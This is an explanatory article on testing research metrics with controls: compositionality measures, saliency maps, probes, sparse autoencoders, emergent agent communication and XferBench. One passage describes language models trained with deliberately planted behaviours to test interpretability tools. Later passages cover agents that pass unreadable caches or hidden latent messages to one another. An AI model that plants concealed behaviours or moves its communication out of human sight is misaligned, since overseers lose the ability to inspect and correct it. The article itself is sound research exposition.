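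This stops working if the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. If the entangled code kept only the remainder after dividing by 25, no sum of a color part and a shape part could do better on average than guessing all 25 letters with equal probability. The second letter of language B follows such a wrapped sum, which is why addition could do no better than half a c and half a d. In the published example, which has only five colors and five shapes, the formula divides by 10, so no two different sums or differences share a remainder. TRE's success there therefore doesn't extend to every code with a simple rule. The entangled and rotated codes in that example also differ only in their choice of letters, so the six codes may amount to only five separate tests.

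### Do the test cases assume the answer?

Korbak and colleagues labeled the six codes compositional, and so decided in advance that a metric that scores them low is wrong. Someone who thinks every letter in a compositional code needs its own meaning could conclude instead that TRE is too lenient. The test may also favor TRE, since Korbak and colleagues define compositionality by Montague's condition, on which TRE is based.

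The negative controls partly answer this objection. A lenient metric would also give random codes good scores. TRE did so only when a neural network learned its rule, and that version also missed the context-sensitive code.

Another reply is that some of the codes resemble human language. People use negation, rely on word order and leave out what the listener doesn't need. This reply is strong for three of the codes but weak for the entangled and rotated ones, because no ordinary word means "color minus shape", and the arithmetic depends on an arbitrary numbering of the colors. The failure on the context-sensitive code is therefore more serious than the failure on the entangled one for anyone interested in human-like composition.

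Researchers can also avoid the dispute by making the conclusion conditional. Topographic similarity gives low scores to codes in which each letter depends on both attributes, whatever those codes are called. Researchers can then decide whether they want a metric that does this.

A graded set of test languages would avoid a yes-or-no verdict. *Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (Jakubauskaitė, Alhama and Le, 2024) describes work on a set of grammars that range from minimally to highly compositional, some of them with case marking or with words that have several meanings. But someone still has to decide which grammars are more compositional.

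### Human language as a positive control

A human language such as English is an attractive positive control because almost everyone agrees that it is largely compositional, and nobody designed it to favor a particular metric. Entropy and XferBench can be computed from text alone, but topographic similarity, disentanglement, context independence and TRE also require the meaning of each message, already divided into attributes. Captions for images with labeled objects are a convenient source of both.

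Topographic similarity depends on what counts as a symbol, even in a tiny piece of English. If the messages are "red circle", "red square", "blue circle" and "blue square", and each word is one symbol, the score is 1. If each letter is a symbol, turning "red" into "blue" takes 4 edits, turning "circle" into "square" takes 5, and changing both takes 9. The score falls to 0.87, though the messages are the same, because changing the shape now takes more edits than changing the color.

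A low score for English would therefore be a reason to check the inputs first. Boldt and Mortensen's morpheme-finding algorithm paired "skier" with a person plus skis because the image labels list these separately. A metric that rewards having one property per word would lower English's score for this pairing, even though the cause is how the images were labeled. English also has idioms like "gravy train", so even a perfect metric shouldn't give it the maximum score.

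If the score stayed low with sensible units and attributes, the metric would be a bad measure of the compositionality of human languages. It could still be a good measure of something narrower, such as whether each position in a message encodes one attribute. A high score would mean little without a negative control, such as the same captions assigned to the wrong images.

### Negative controls in interpretability

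Researchers who study the internals of trained networks seldom have a positive control, because nobody knows for certain what a large network has learned. Negative controls are easier to make. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so a measure of learning should give it a low score.

An early test of this idea used saliency maps, which score each pixel by how much it mattered to a network's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomized the weights of an image classifier in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Two common methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, gave different maps once the weights were random. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, hardly changed, so they couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned. They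 looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, and an edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

For another method, integrated gradients, the result depended on how one compared the maps. A bird was still visible in the map after several steps of randomization, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the comparison took the sign of the values into account.

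*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the conclusion about guided backpropagation, finding that the result of the weight test depends on the images. In a photograph of a single bird, the bird's outline is a reasonable saliency map for a trained network, but an edge detector would also find it. The paper's later experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. So its maps of ordinary photographs are poor evidence of what a network has learned, but the method can respond to learning when the images allow it. Researchers still use the weight test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

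### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal state. If it is accurate, the state may encode the property, or the probe may just have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a meaningless task as well. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. There is no grammar to find, and a probe can succeed only by memorizing words. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

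| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units can memorize nearly anything, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4).

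*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity seems misleading. Its new kind of probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other evidence suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that a network's states can't contain the answers to a random task. Each random tag depends only on the word, so a state that identifies the word contains all the information a probe needs to predict the tag.

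A control works best when it isolates a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's chain of reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random success above a random failure. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they must have been using something besides position.

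### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for a concept. Researchers often evaluate the features with automated interpretability scores. To compute a score, one language model describes the texts that activate a feature, and a model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it.

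Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculated these scores for language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies with random weights. They also ran a stricter negative control, in which every occurrence of a word entered the network as fresh random noise, and features from this control scored near chance. But in the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models.

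This is probably because a random network still passes along which word it received. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, and a network needs no training to have one. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks responded to only a few distinct words at every depth, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers. The score may therefore be a reasonable measure of whether people can describe a feature, but it doesn't show that the feature came from training. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders find more in trained networks. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in their smaller models, and earlier experiments with one-layer language models and with chess had found clear differences.

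Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, also found high scores on a randomly initialized GPT-2. They suggest retraining the autoencoder from different random starts and checking whether a feature reappears. On the trained GPT-2, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders on average, while features from the random network were not reproducible.

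Another control is to randomize the autoencoder and leave the network alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and concluded that partly random autoencoders match fully trained ones on standard metrics. One scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. But training could still turn each of its feature directions by up to 37 degrees from the random start, which leaves plenty of room for learning. When they froze the directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and scores for editing a specific fact in the network fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. On a test of how well single features identify concepts, the frozen and fully trained autoencoders both scored 0.70. This negative control is therefore much stronger evidence against the concept test than against variance explained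 or the editing scores.

Some metrics score the negative control higher than the trained system. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited a standard benchmark suite and found two metrics whose scores fell during training, at least in the versions that delete 500 features at a time. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), the metric CKNNA scored an untrained autoencoder higher than trained ones. Such a metric is worse than one that can't distinguish trained from untrained systems, because anyone using it to choose between designs could discard the improvements.

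*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such controls routine. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper calls a comparison with random weights a low bar, since it can show that training made a difference without showing that an explanation is correct. It also suggests milder controls, such as randomizing one block of a network or using a partly trained copy, which can rule out more specific alternatives.

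### From constructed cases to trained systems

Constructed cases are usually tidier than trained systems. Most of Korbak and colleagues' codes use two-letter messages for objects with two attributes. Morphemes in trained agents' languages are often longer than one symbol, so a metric could do well on all nine codes and still miss the structure of these languages.

Small changes to a constructed case can also change the result. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial network states from 3,200 known features and measured how many of them different autoencoders recovered. When all the features were equally common, a type called TopK recovered 99.9%. When a few were common and most were rare, which is closer to real networks, it recovered 43% and the three other types recovered only 7–9%. All four explained 71% of the variance in this harder case, so explained variance could not be used to tell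 which autoencoder had recovered more of the true features.

How a researcher plants a property can affect a test's result as much as which property is planted. Safety researchers often test interpretability tools on "model organisms", which are language models with a deliberately planted behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviors, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that each behavior appeared about equally often. One tool, a language model trained to describe another model's internal states, identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

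The training method that made a behavior easiest to find also varied with the behavior, the tool and the base model. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, so the gaps may be different in larger ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on behaviors planted in several ways. This would show how much a tool's score depends on the planting method, but not which method best imitates a behavior that nobody planted.

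## Detecting communication between agents

Researchers can also create a negative control by changing how they train a system. Lowe and colleagues did this in 2019 to test speaker consistency, a plausible metric for whether agents communicate. During training, they replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so the agents could not communicate, but the scores barely changed.

Success in a signalling game shows that some information passed between the agents. In games where agents also move around, trade or collect rewards, they may succeed through those actions alone, so the researcher needs other evidence of communication.

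### Signalling and listening

Lowe and colleagues split communication into two conditions. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than a message of all zeros would. An agent that sends a certain message only before a certain action shows positive signalling even if no other agent receives the message. An agent can also show positive listening without learning anything, for example if it bases its actions on messages that another agent picks at random.

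Two of the metrics that Lowe and colleagues examined come from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Speaker consistency is essentially the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

The probabilities are frequencies over many games. Jaques and colleagues rescaled the score to run from 0 to 1, but Lowe and colleagues did not. Speaker consistency measures signalling. Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula, except that a is the other agent's next action, and is meant to measure listening.

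Lowe and colleagues proposed a third metric, the causal influence of communication, or CIC. Jaques and colleagues developed a variant independently. To compute it, one stops the game just before the listener acts, feeds the listener each possible message in turn, and records how likely each action becomes. In game g, the joint probability of a message and an action is

p_g(a, m) = π_listener(a | o, m) × π_speaker(m)

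where o is what the listener observes, and each π is an agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each of its choices. CIC is the mutual information calculated from these probabilities within each game, then averaged over games. Instantaneous coordination pools all the games first and calculates the mutual information once.

### A listener that instantaneous coordination misses

The order of pooling and calculating matters a great deal. Lowe and colleagues give the example of a speaker that truthfully announces its next move and a listener that always picks the best reply. The payoffs are random and change every game, so the best reply changes too. If each agent has two possible moves, there are four equally likely patterns:

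| | Best reply to "left" | Best reply to "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | A | B |
| Pattern 2 | B | A |
| Pattern 3 | A | A |
| Pattern 4 | B | B |

Over many games, the listener answers "left" with A half the time and with B half the time, and does the same for "right". Counts of how often messages and actions occur together therefore show no relation between them, so instantaneous coordination is expected to be zero even though the listener takes every message into account.

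CIC does better here. Suppose the speaker chooses left and right equally often in every game. In patterns 1 and 2, changing the message always changes the reply, which gives 1 bit. In patterns 3 and 4 it never does, which gives 0. The average is 0.5 bits.

### The scrambling experiment

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games of this kind, with two, four or eight actions per agent. In each round, each agent saw both agents' payoffs and sent the other one message without penalty, and then both acted at the same time. Their interests overlapped only partly. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to signal. When the payoffs were random, speaker consistency rose well above its value for random messages. Context independence also rose, and a plot of one pair's behavior showed an agent clearly announcing its next action. Most researchers would probably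 have concluded that the agents were communicating.

The experimenters then retrained the agents under several other conditions. The table shows speaker consistency in nats (the maximum with two actions is 0.693).

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
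| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no clear difference, so the agents can't have learned to signal because it was useful. The last two rows suggest where the signals came from. Each agent normally used one network, whose shared layers fed separate outputs for actions and messages. Choosing good actions requires the shared layers to separate situations that call for different actions, so the message output receives inputs already sorted by action.

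Suppose the last layer shared by the action and message outputs held a single number, positive when the agent is about to go left and negative when it is about to go right. The message output multiplies this number by a weight for each symbol, and the symbol with the highest result is the most likely to be sent. With random weights, say 0.3 for x and −0.5 for y, the agent will be more likely to send x before going left and y before going right, even though it was never trained to announce its moves. Separate networks for actions and messages have no shared layer to cause this, and with them speaker consistency nearly vanished with two and eight actions and fell by about three quarters with four.

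To find out why the agents didn't use these accidental signals, Lowe and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict the other agent's action with and without its message. Leaving out the message hardly reduced the classifiers' accuracy, because the payoffs already contained most of the same information.

The accident doesn't depend on one training method. Agents trained with a different algorithm, and with a memory of the previous five rounds, had speaker consistencies of 0.169, 0.130 and 0.269 with normal messages and 0.195, 0.127 and 0.208 with scrambled ones. Lowe and colleagues suspect it could happen wherever messages and actions share layers, a common design, but they don't claim it happens often.

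Speaker consistency did measure signalling correctly throughout. The mistake would have been to treat it as a measure of communication.

### A gap between the formula and the reported numbers

Lowe and colleagues also used CIC to argue that the messages had little effect on the listeners. They reported how many games had a CIC within 2% of its minimum, the value they say it takes when changing the message does not affect the action.

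| Actions | Messages | Reported minimum | Games within 2% of it | Largest value the definition allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.386 | 89.3% | 0.693 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.792 | 97.9% | 1.386 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.303 | 99.9% | 2.079 |

These minima can't be values of CIC as defined, so the published numbers measure something else. Mutual information is zero when messages have no effect, but the reported minima are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available messages. They also exceed the logarithm of the number of actions (the last column), which is the upper limit for any mutual information between a message and an action.

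This makes it unsafe to compare them with CIC scores from other papers. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), for example, interprets a CIC of 1.0 as extreme sensitivity to messages, but 1.0 is below all three of these minima. The percentages don't apply to the formula either, because if the minimum were zero, "within 2% of the minimum" would mean exactly zero.

The main result still holds because it doesn't rely on CIC. Speaker consistency was as high with scrambled messages as with real ones, and the agents earned about the same rewards: 1.43 normally and 1.42 with scrambling in the smallest game, 1.63 and 1.60 in the middle one, and 1.12 and 1.13 in the largest. The messages were therefore of little or no use to the agents. The stronger claim, that changing a message almost never changed what the listener did, is less certain. The listeners' weights don't resolve the question,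 since those on the message were about as large as those on the payoffs. Running the CIC program on a listener built to ignore messages would have revealed the discrepancy, because the correct CIC for such a listener is zero.

### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose two agents can both see the weather. One signals "rain" whenever it rains, and the other takes an umbrella whenever it rains but ignores all messages. If it rains on half of all days, instantaneous coordination is 1 bit, the highest possible score for two actions. Instantaneous coordination is therefore not sufficient evidence of positive listening when agents have information in common, although Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient. The agents in the payoff games had all their information in common.

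Because the message always agrees with the weather, more days of observation can't show which one the second agent is responding to. An experimenter can find out by sending "dry" on a rainy day. If the second agent still takes the umbrella, the message had no effect. Saying that an agent listens means that it would act differently if the message were different. Testing this generally requires an intervention or strong assumptions about what else affects the listener.

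Interventions are unusually easy with neural networks, since one can rerun the same network with one input changed. Jaques and colleagues point out that everything else must stay fixed, including the listener's memory and current view. Otherwise, if an earlier event affected both the message and the memory, its effect on the listener could be mistaken for an effect of the message.

Some later work has kept the term "positive listening" but dropped the intervention. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured it by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. The agents hunted prey on a grid. Two hunters might see the same animal, so one hunter's message could predict the other's move even if the other ignored the message. The agents probably did communicate, since they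 earned far more with messages than without when they couldn't see one another. But the classifier's accuracy doesn't show how much of their behavior the messages caused.

### Choosing the replacement message

The simplest intervention is to replace the messages with zeros and see whether performance falls. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on this, because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs. An agent that has never received a string of zeros may behave erratically when it does, even if the usual messages carry no information. Their own definition of positive listening has this weakness, since it compares a real message with zeros. To measure how much communication helps, they recommend training a second set of agents without a channel from the start. Lazaridou and Baroni note that even then, a channel can help agents learn by giving their networks extra capacity, even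 if it carries no useful messages.

*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) proposed a stricter definition that compares messages with each other. A listener has sensitivity s to a message if at least s other messages would have led it to act differently. For example, an agent that wakes up at any sound behaves differently after a message than after silence, so it passes the original test, but its sensitivity is only 1 because every sound has the same effect.

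Higher sensitivity isn't always better. If two symbols are synonyms, a listener that treats them alike will score lower than one that doesn't. The definition also counts even a tiny change in an action's probability as a difference. Cope and Schoots reserve the term "sensitively listening" for a score equal to the number of messages or the number of possible observations, whichever is smaller. When there are at least as many possible observations as messages, no listener can reach that score, because a message can't differ from itself.

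They also refined the definition of signalling, so that a speaker signals a particular observation only if its message still depends on that observation once everything else it has seen and done is known. For example, a speaker that reports the temperature will send different messages in summer and winter. But if the season makes no difference to the message once the temperature is known, the speaker is signalling the temperature, not the season.

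CIC avoids strange messages by weighting each one by how likely the speaker was to send it, but this weighting can make CIC miss successful communication. In a signalling game, a good sender might always use the same message for a red circle. That message then has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0, so there is nothing to compare it with, and the mutual information is zero. The algorithm Lowe and colleagues published would therefore give a perfect pair of agents the lowest possible score. This example shows that high CIC isn't necessary for positive listening, although Lazaridou and Baroni's survey describes it as both necessary and sufficient.

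Jaques and colleagues' version can avoid the problem because it weights each message by its probability given what the listener sees, and the listener doesn't know which object the sender saw. With four equally likely objects, all visible to the listener, a sender and listener that communicate perfectly would score 2 bits.

### Effects that come later

One-step CIC measures only a message's effect on the listener's next action. If the speaker tells the listener where to go after it finishes its current job, the effect may not appear for many steps. A message may also take several symbols that mean little individually. Testing every sequence quickly becomes impractical, because five symbols over ten steps give about 9.8 million sequences. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a sample of them.

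Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended CIC to cover all the messages an agent has received so far:

CIC = H(action | history without messages) − H(action | history with messages)

They estimated the first term by training a network to predict the listener's choices from everything except the messages. An error in that network's predictions becomes an error in the score.

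They also measured a later outcome directly. In their treasure game, one agent could see treasure at the bottom of a tunnel but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search for it. After 100 steps, they replaced the messages with the symbol most strongly associated with one tunnel and timed how long the searching agent took to get there. In a typical pair it took 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone. In the best pair it took 41 instead of 85. This is good evidence of listening, because an agent that was merely confused by the repeated symbol would have had no reason to go to that tunnel sooner.

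Averaging over time can hide communication too. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Among agents trained to be influential, instantaneous coordination was high only in those moments. This is partly expected, because those moments were selected for high influence, but it shows how a score averaged over a whole game could miss brief, important exchanges.

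Agents may also communicate outside the message channel, which swapping messages would not reveal. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took, whatever the messages contained. One of Jaques and colleagues' agents moved only when it was pursuing an apple, so another agent could infer from its movement that there was an apple out of view.

### Messages that change nothing

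An agent that has already seen the rain gains nothing from the message "rain", even if it would have relied on that message indoors. CIC will be low, as it would be for an agent that doesn't understand the message. The listeners in the payoff games could have been either kind, because the payoffs made the messages nearly redundant.

Influence can also fall as an agent improves. In *Mastering emergent language* (2019), a trained guide sent messages to a new learner in a navigation task. CIC tended to fall during training on all but one level, apparently because the learner became more confident and depended less on the guide. The falling score doesn't mean the learner was forgetting the language.

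A researcher can test whether a listener understands redundant messages by hiding its other source of information or by sending it a false message. Hiding the information tests whether the listener can use the message when it needs to. A false message is a harder test, because a listener that understands "dry" may still reasonably act on the rain it observes.

### Language model agents

Agents built on language models usually exchange text, but some newer systems pass on a model's internal states instead. In one called LatentMAS, each model passes the next its key-value cache, the intermediate results it stores while processing text. People can't read a cache, and a better test score doesn't show that the receiver used the cache's content. Three papers from 2026 tested whether the receiver uses the content by swapping in a message produced for a different example, so that the receiver gets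 a familiar kind of message with the wrong content.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) adapts positive signalling, positive listening and CIC to LatentMAS. It also splits the change in accuracy into the effect of receiving another example's message instead of none and the further effect of receiving the right message. The table gives the results in percentage points for two sizes of Qwen3 on two mathematics benchmarks.

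| Model and benchmark | Another example's message | Right content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.17 | +5.17 | −1.00 |
| 8B, GSM8K | +3.96 | −2.29 | +1.67 |
| 4B, MATH-500 | +8.33 | +6.67 | +15.00 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | +8.13 | +1.88 | +10.00 |

In the first row, the total is small because messages had two substantial effects that nearly canceled out. In the last row, any message at all produced most of the ten-point gain, so the gain isn't good evidence of communication. The samples had only 40 to 100 problems each, and the 1.88-point effect could easily be zero.

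A message can also be useful without coming from another agent. On GSM8K, the 4B model did about as well with a message it had generated for itself as with the sender's. CIC didn't predict usefulness either. In some runs, the receiver's predictions changed a lot but its accuracy didn't improve.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) dealt with redundancy by testing LatentMAS both when the receiver needed the message and when it didn't. In the first case, the sender saw four made-up facts, and the receiver had to answer a multiple-choice question about them without seeing them. An 8B model was right every time with the correct cache and 23–25% of the time, about chance, with a cache of irrelevant facts. With a cache from another example, it was right only about 11% of the time. Nearly two thirds of its answers matched that other example's answer, so it was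 clearly using the cache's content.

On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problems alone, the cache's content made little difference. In all seven tests with Qwen3 models, the benefit of the right cache over a mismatched one was statistically within 2.8 points of zero. That margin was the average gain reported for LatentMAS. The 8B model, which had used the cache perfectly when the task required it, gained almost nothing from the right cache on these benchmarks. Without the test on made-up facts, these results could have suggested that the channel didn't work. That test alone, however, could have suggested that the channel explained the benchmark gains.

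The two papers differ on how much the right content helped the 4B model on GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues found that it added 1.5 points, while Zhang and Emu found that it added 5.2. Cheng and colleagues' estimate is more precise because they used 500 problems and five runs, compared with Zhang and Emu's 100 problems and three runs, but differences in setup could also explain part of the gap.

Their results also show that a blank message can be misleading. On a set of medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the 8B model's score by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered the score by only 0.4. Someone who tried only zeros would probably have concluded that the receiver relied on what the sender had worked out about the question.

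Even when the receiver needs a message, the channel may fail to carry it. Cheng and colleagues ran the made-up-facts test on C2C, which translates one model's cache for a different model. The receiver answered 114 to 117 of 500 questions correctly with the right cache and 104 to 126 with the wrong one, so they detected no transfer of the facts. With KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, the right content added about 9 points.

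Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, studied models that write by repeatedly revising a whole answer. They trained a small channel between two such models and gave each model one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from another question. Gazzaev and colleagues report the 34-point difference between right and wrong messages as the effect of content. This is a fair measure of how strongly content affected the receiver, but it overstates how much the messages helped, because the right messages raised accuracy by only 8.2 points and the other 25.8 points come from wrong messages lowering it.

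The timing of messages also mattered. A single exchange just before the final answer raised accuracy to 87.8%, better than four exchanges along the way. In another task, one model's input specified which of ten codes to look up, and the other's contained the list. Exchanging messages along the way gave 100% accuracy, but a single late exchange gave 10.8%, because the model with the list received the request too late to send the right code. The first message in that task matters only through the reply it produces, so a metric that measures only effects on the next step could miss it.

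Swapping in another example's message would probably be less informative for agents that exchange text. A capable model could notice that the message is about a different question and ignore it, so its accuracy might not drop even if it reads relevant messages carefully. A better test would change one fact in a relevant message and check whether the answer changes to match. Gazzaev and colleagues ran an equivalent test on hidden messages by changing the fact given to the sender. The receiver switched to the new answer every time in the code task, and 72.9% of the time in a simpler task with a smaller model.

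## Measuring how closely an emergent language resembles human language

Two agents can depend on each other's messages and still use a code that is clearly unlike human language. *ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) collects 73 sets of messages from seven published systems. In one set, a sender guides a receiver through a grid of rooms with a success rate above 90%, using almost only the symbols 3 and 7 and sometimes sending the same one sixteen times in a row.

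This code is good enough for the game, but it would be poor evidence about how human languages develop and poor training text for a language model. Boldt and Mortensen's benchmark, XferBench, scores emergent languages by those last two standards.

### From quality to usefulness

Boldt and Mortensen defined a better emergent language as one that is more similar to human language. To make this definition computable, they assumed that a more similar language better prepares a neural network to learn human languages, so its usefulness for that purpose can serve as a proxy for similarity.

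The first step is to choose a purpose. Most applications of emergent languages, such as studying how language arose or producing artificial training text, depend on resemblance to human language. But someone who wants two warehouse robots to coordinate could reasonably prefer the code with 3s and 7s. Boldt and Mortensen allow for this by claiming only that similarity is a meaningful notion of quality, not necessarily the best one.

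The second step is an empirical claim, and research on human languages supports it. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained networks of an older type on different sources. They then froze everything in each network except its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and trained those on Spanish. The table shows the resulting perplexity (lower is better), the number of equally likely words that would leave a model just as uncertain.

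| First trained on | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Portuguese | 61 |
| English | 85 |
| Japanese | 108 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Matching pairs of symbols, nested like brackets | 171 |
| Matching pairs of symbols, not nested | 170 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Random words, all equally frequent | 514 |

Every human language tested did better than every other kind of source. Differences from Spanish in 49 grammatical features, such as word order, accounted for 78% of the variation in results among the human languages.

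XferBench relies on the reverse inference, that useful messages resemble human language, but messages can be useful for other reasons. *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the technique XferBench builds on, reports an example. When models were trained on 2 million tokens of either emergent messages or Spanish Wikipedia, the emergent messages were consistently better preparation for ten other human languages. With 30 million tokens, Spanish was usually better. The amount of training data can't change which of the two is more like the other languages, so resemblance alone can't explain both results. Yao and colleagues suggest that the emergent messages helped at the smaller size because they were simple and repetitive. XferBench uses 15 million tokens, a size at which Spanish was usually better.

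Later work on larger models raises the same doubt. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reports that models learned ordinary text better after initial training on bracket sequences than after initial training on ordinary text. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used data from grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. They found that 164 million tokens of this data prepared models better than 1.6 billion tokens of natural language.

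These gains are disputed. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement from cellular automata, but the improvement disappeared when the embeddings' random initial values changed. Models trained on artificial data also never predicted ordinary text better than models trained on natural language with the same total computation. Artificial data did help as an extra stage before training on 50 or 100 million tokens of natural language, and XferBench uses far fewer tokens. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that gains depended heavily on the particular training run, which is a good reason to run XferBench more than once.

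In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) found that pre-pretraining on artificial tasks helped models with up to 7 billion parameters when it improved their ability to retrieve information from much earlier in the text. These gains did not consistently come with better judgments of grammar. An emergent language could therefore earn a good XferBench score by training a network to retrieve earlier information, even if it had little else in common with human language.

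### How XferBench computes a score

The only input is a file of messages, so the benchmark works for almost any game. The procedure has five steps:

1. Create a small language model with random weights. It has the same design as GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about 65 million parameters.
2. Train it to predict the next symbol in 15 million tokens of the emergent language, going through them five times. Repeat the messages if there are too few.
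3. Replace the embeddings with new random ones and keep the rest of the network.
4. Make ten copies, and train each on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia in a different language: Basque, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Kazakh, Persian, Romanian or Urdu.
5. Measure each copy's cross-entropy on new text in its language, and average the ten results.

The third step is necessary because symbol 32 in an emergent language is unrelated to item 32 in a Danish vocabulary. Any benefit for Danish must therefore come from the layers in between.

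Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If h(s, t) is the cross-entropy on human language t after training on source s, then

score(s) = (1/10) Σ_t h(s, t)

A score of 5.2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 180, and a score of 5.5 to about 245. Boldt and Mortensen report that a run takes about 5.5 hours on one consumer graphics card.

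### Four predictions

They tested the benchmark on seven human languages, six emergent languages, two artificial bracket languages and two baselines.

| First trained on | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Korean, Arabic | 5.18–5.20 |
| French, Spanish, Russian, Hindi | 5.22–5.25 |
| Best emergent language | 5.30 |
| Bracket languages | 5.34, 5.36 |
| Five other emergent languages | 5.36–5.38 |
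| Nothing | 5.43 |
| Random symbols | 5.50 |

Boldt and Mortensen had stated four hypotheses:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Human languages score best and the baselines worst | Held |
| Human languages score about the same as one another | Held in part |
| Larger vocabularies, longer messages and more text improve the score | Mixed |
| Scores predict performance in machine translation | Held overall |

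The human languages' overall scores were within 0.07 of one another, but they formed two groups whose confidence intervals did not overlap. More surprisingly, Hindi was the worst of the seven human languages as preparation for Urdu (4.46, compared with 4.38 for Korean), even though Hindi and Urdu speakers can usually understand each other. Spanish and Chinese tied on Romanian at 5.12, although Spanish and Romanian are both Romance languages.

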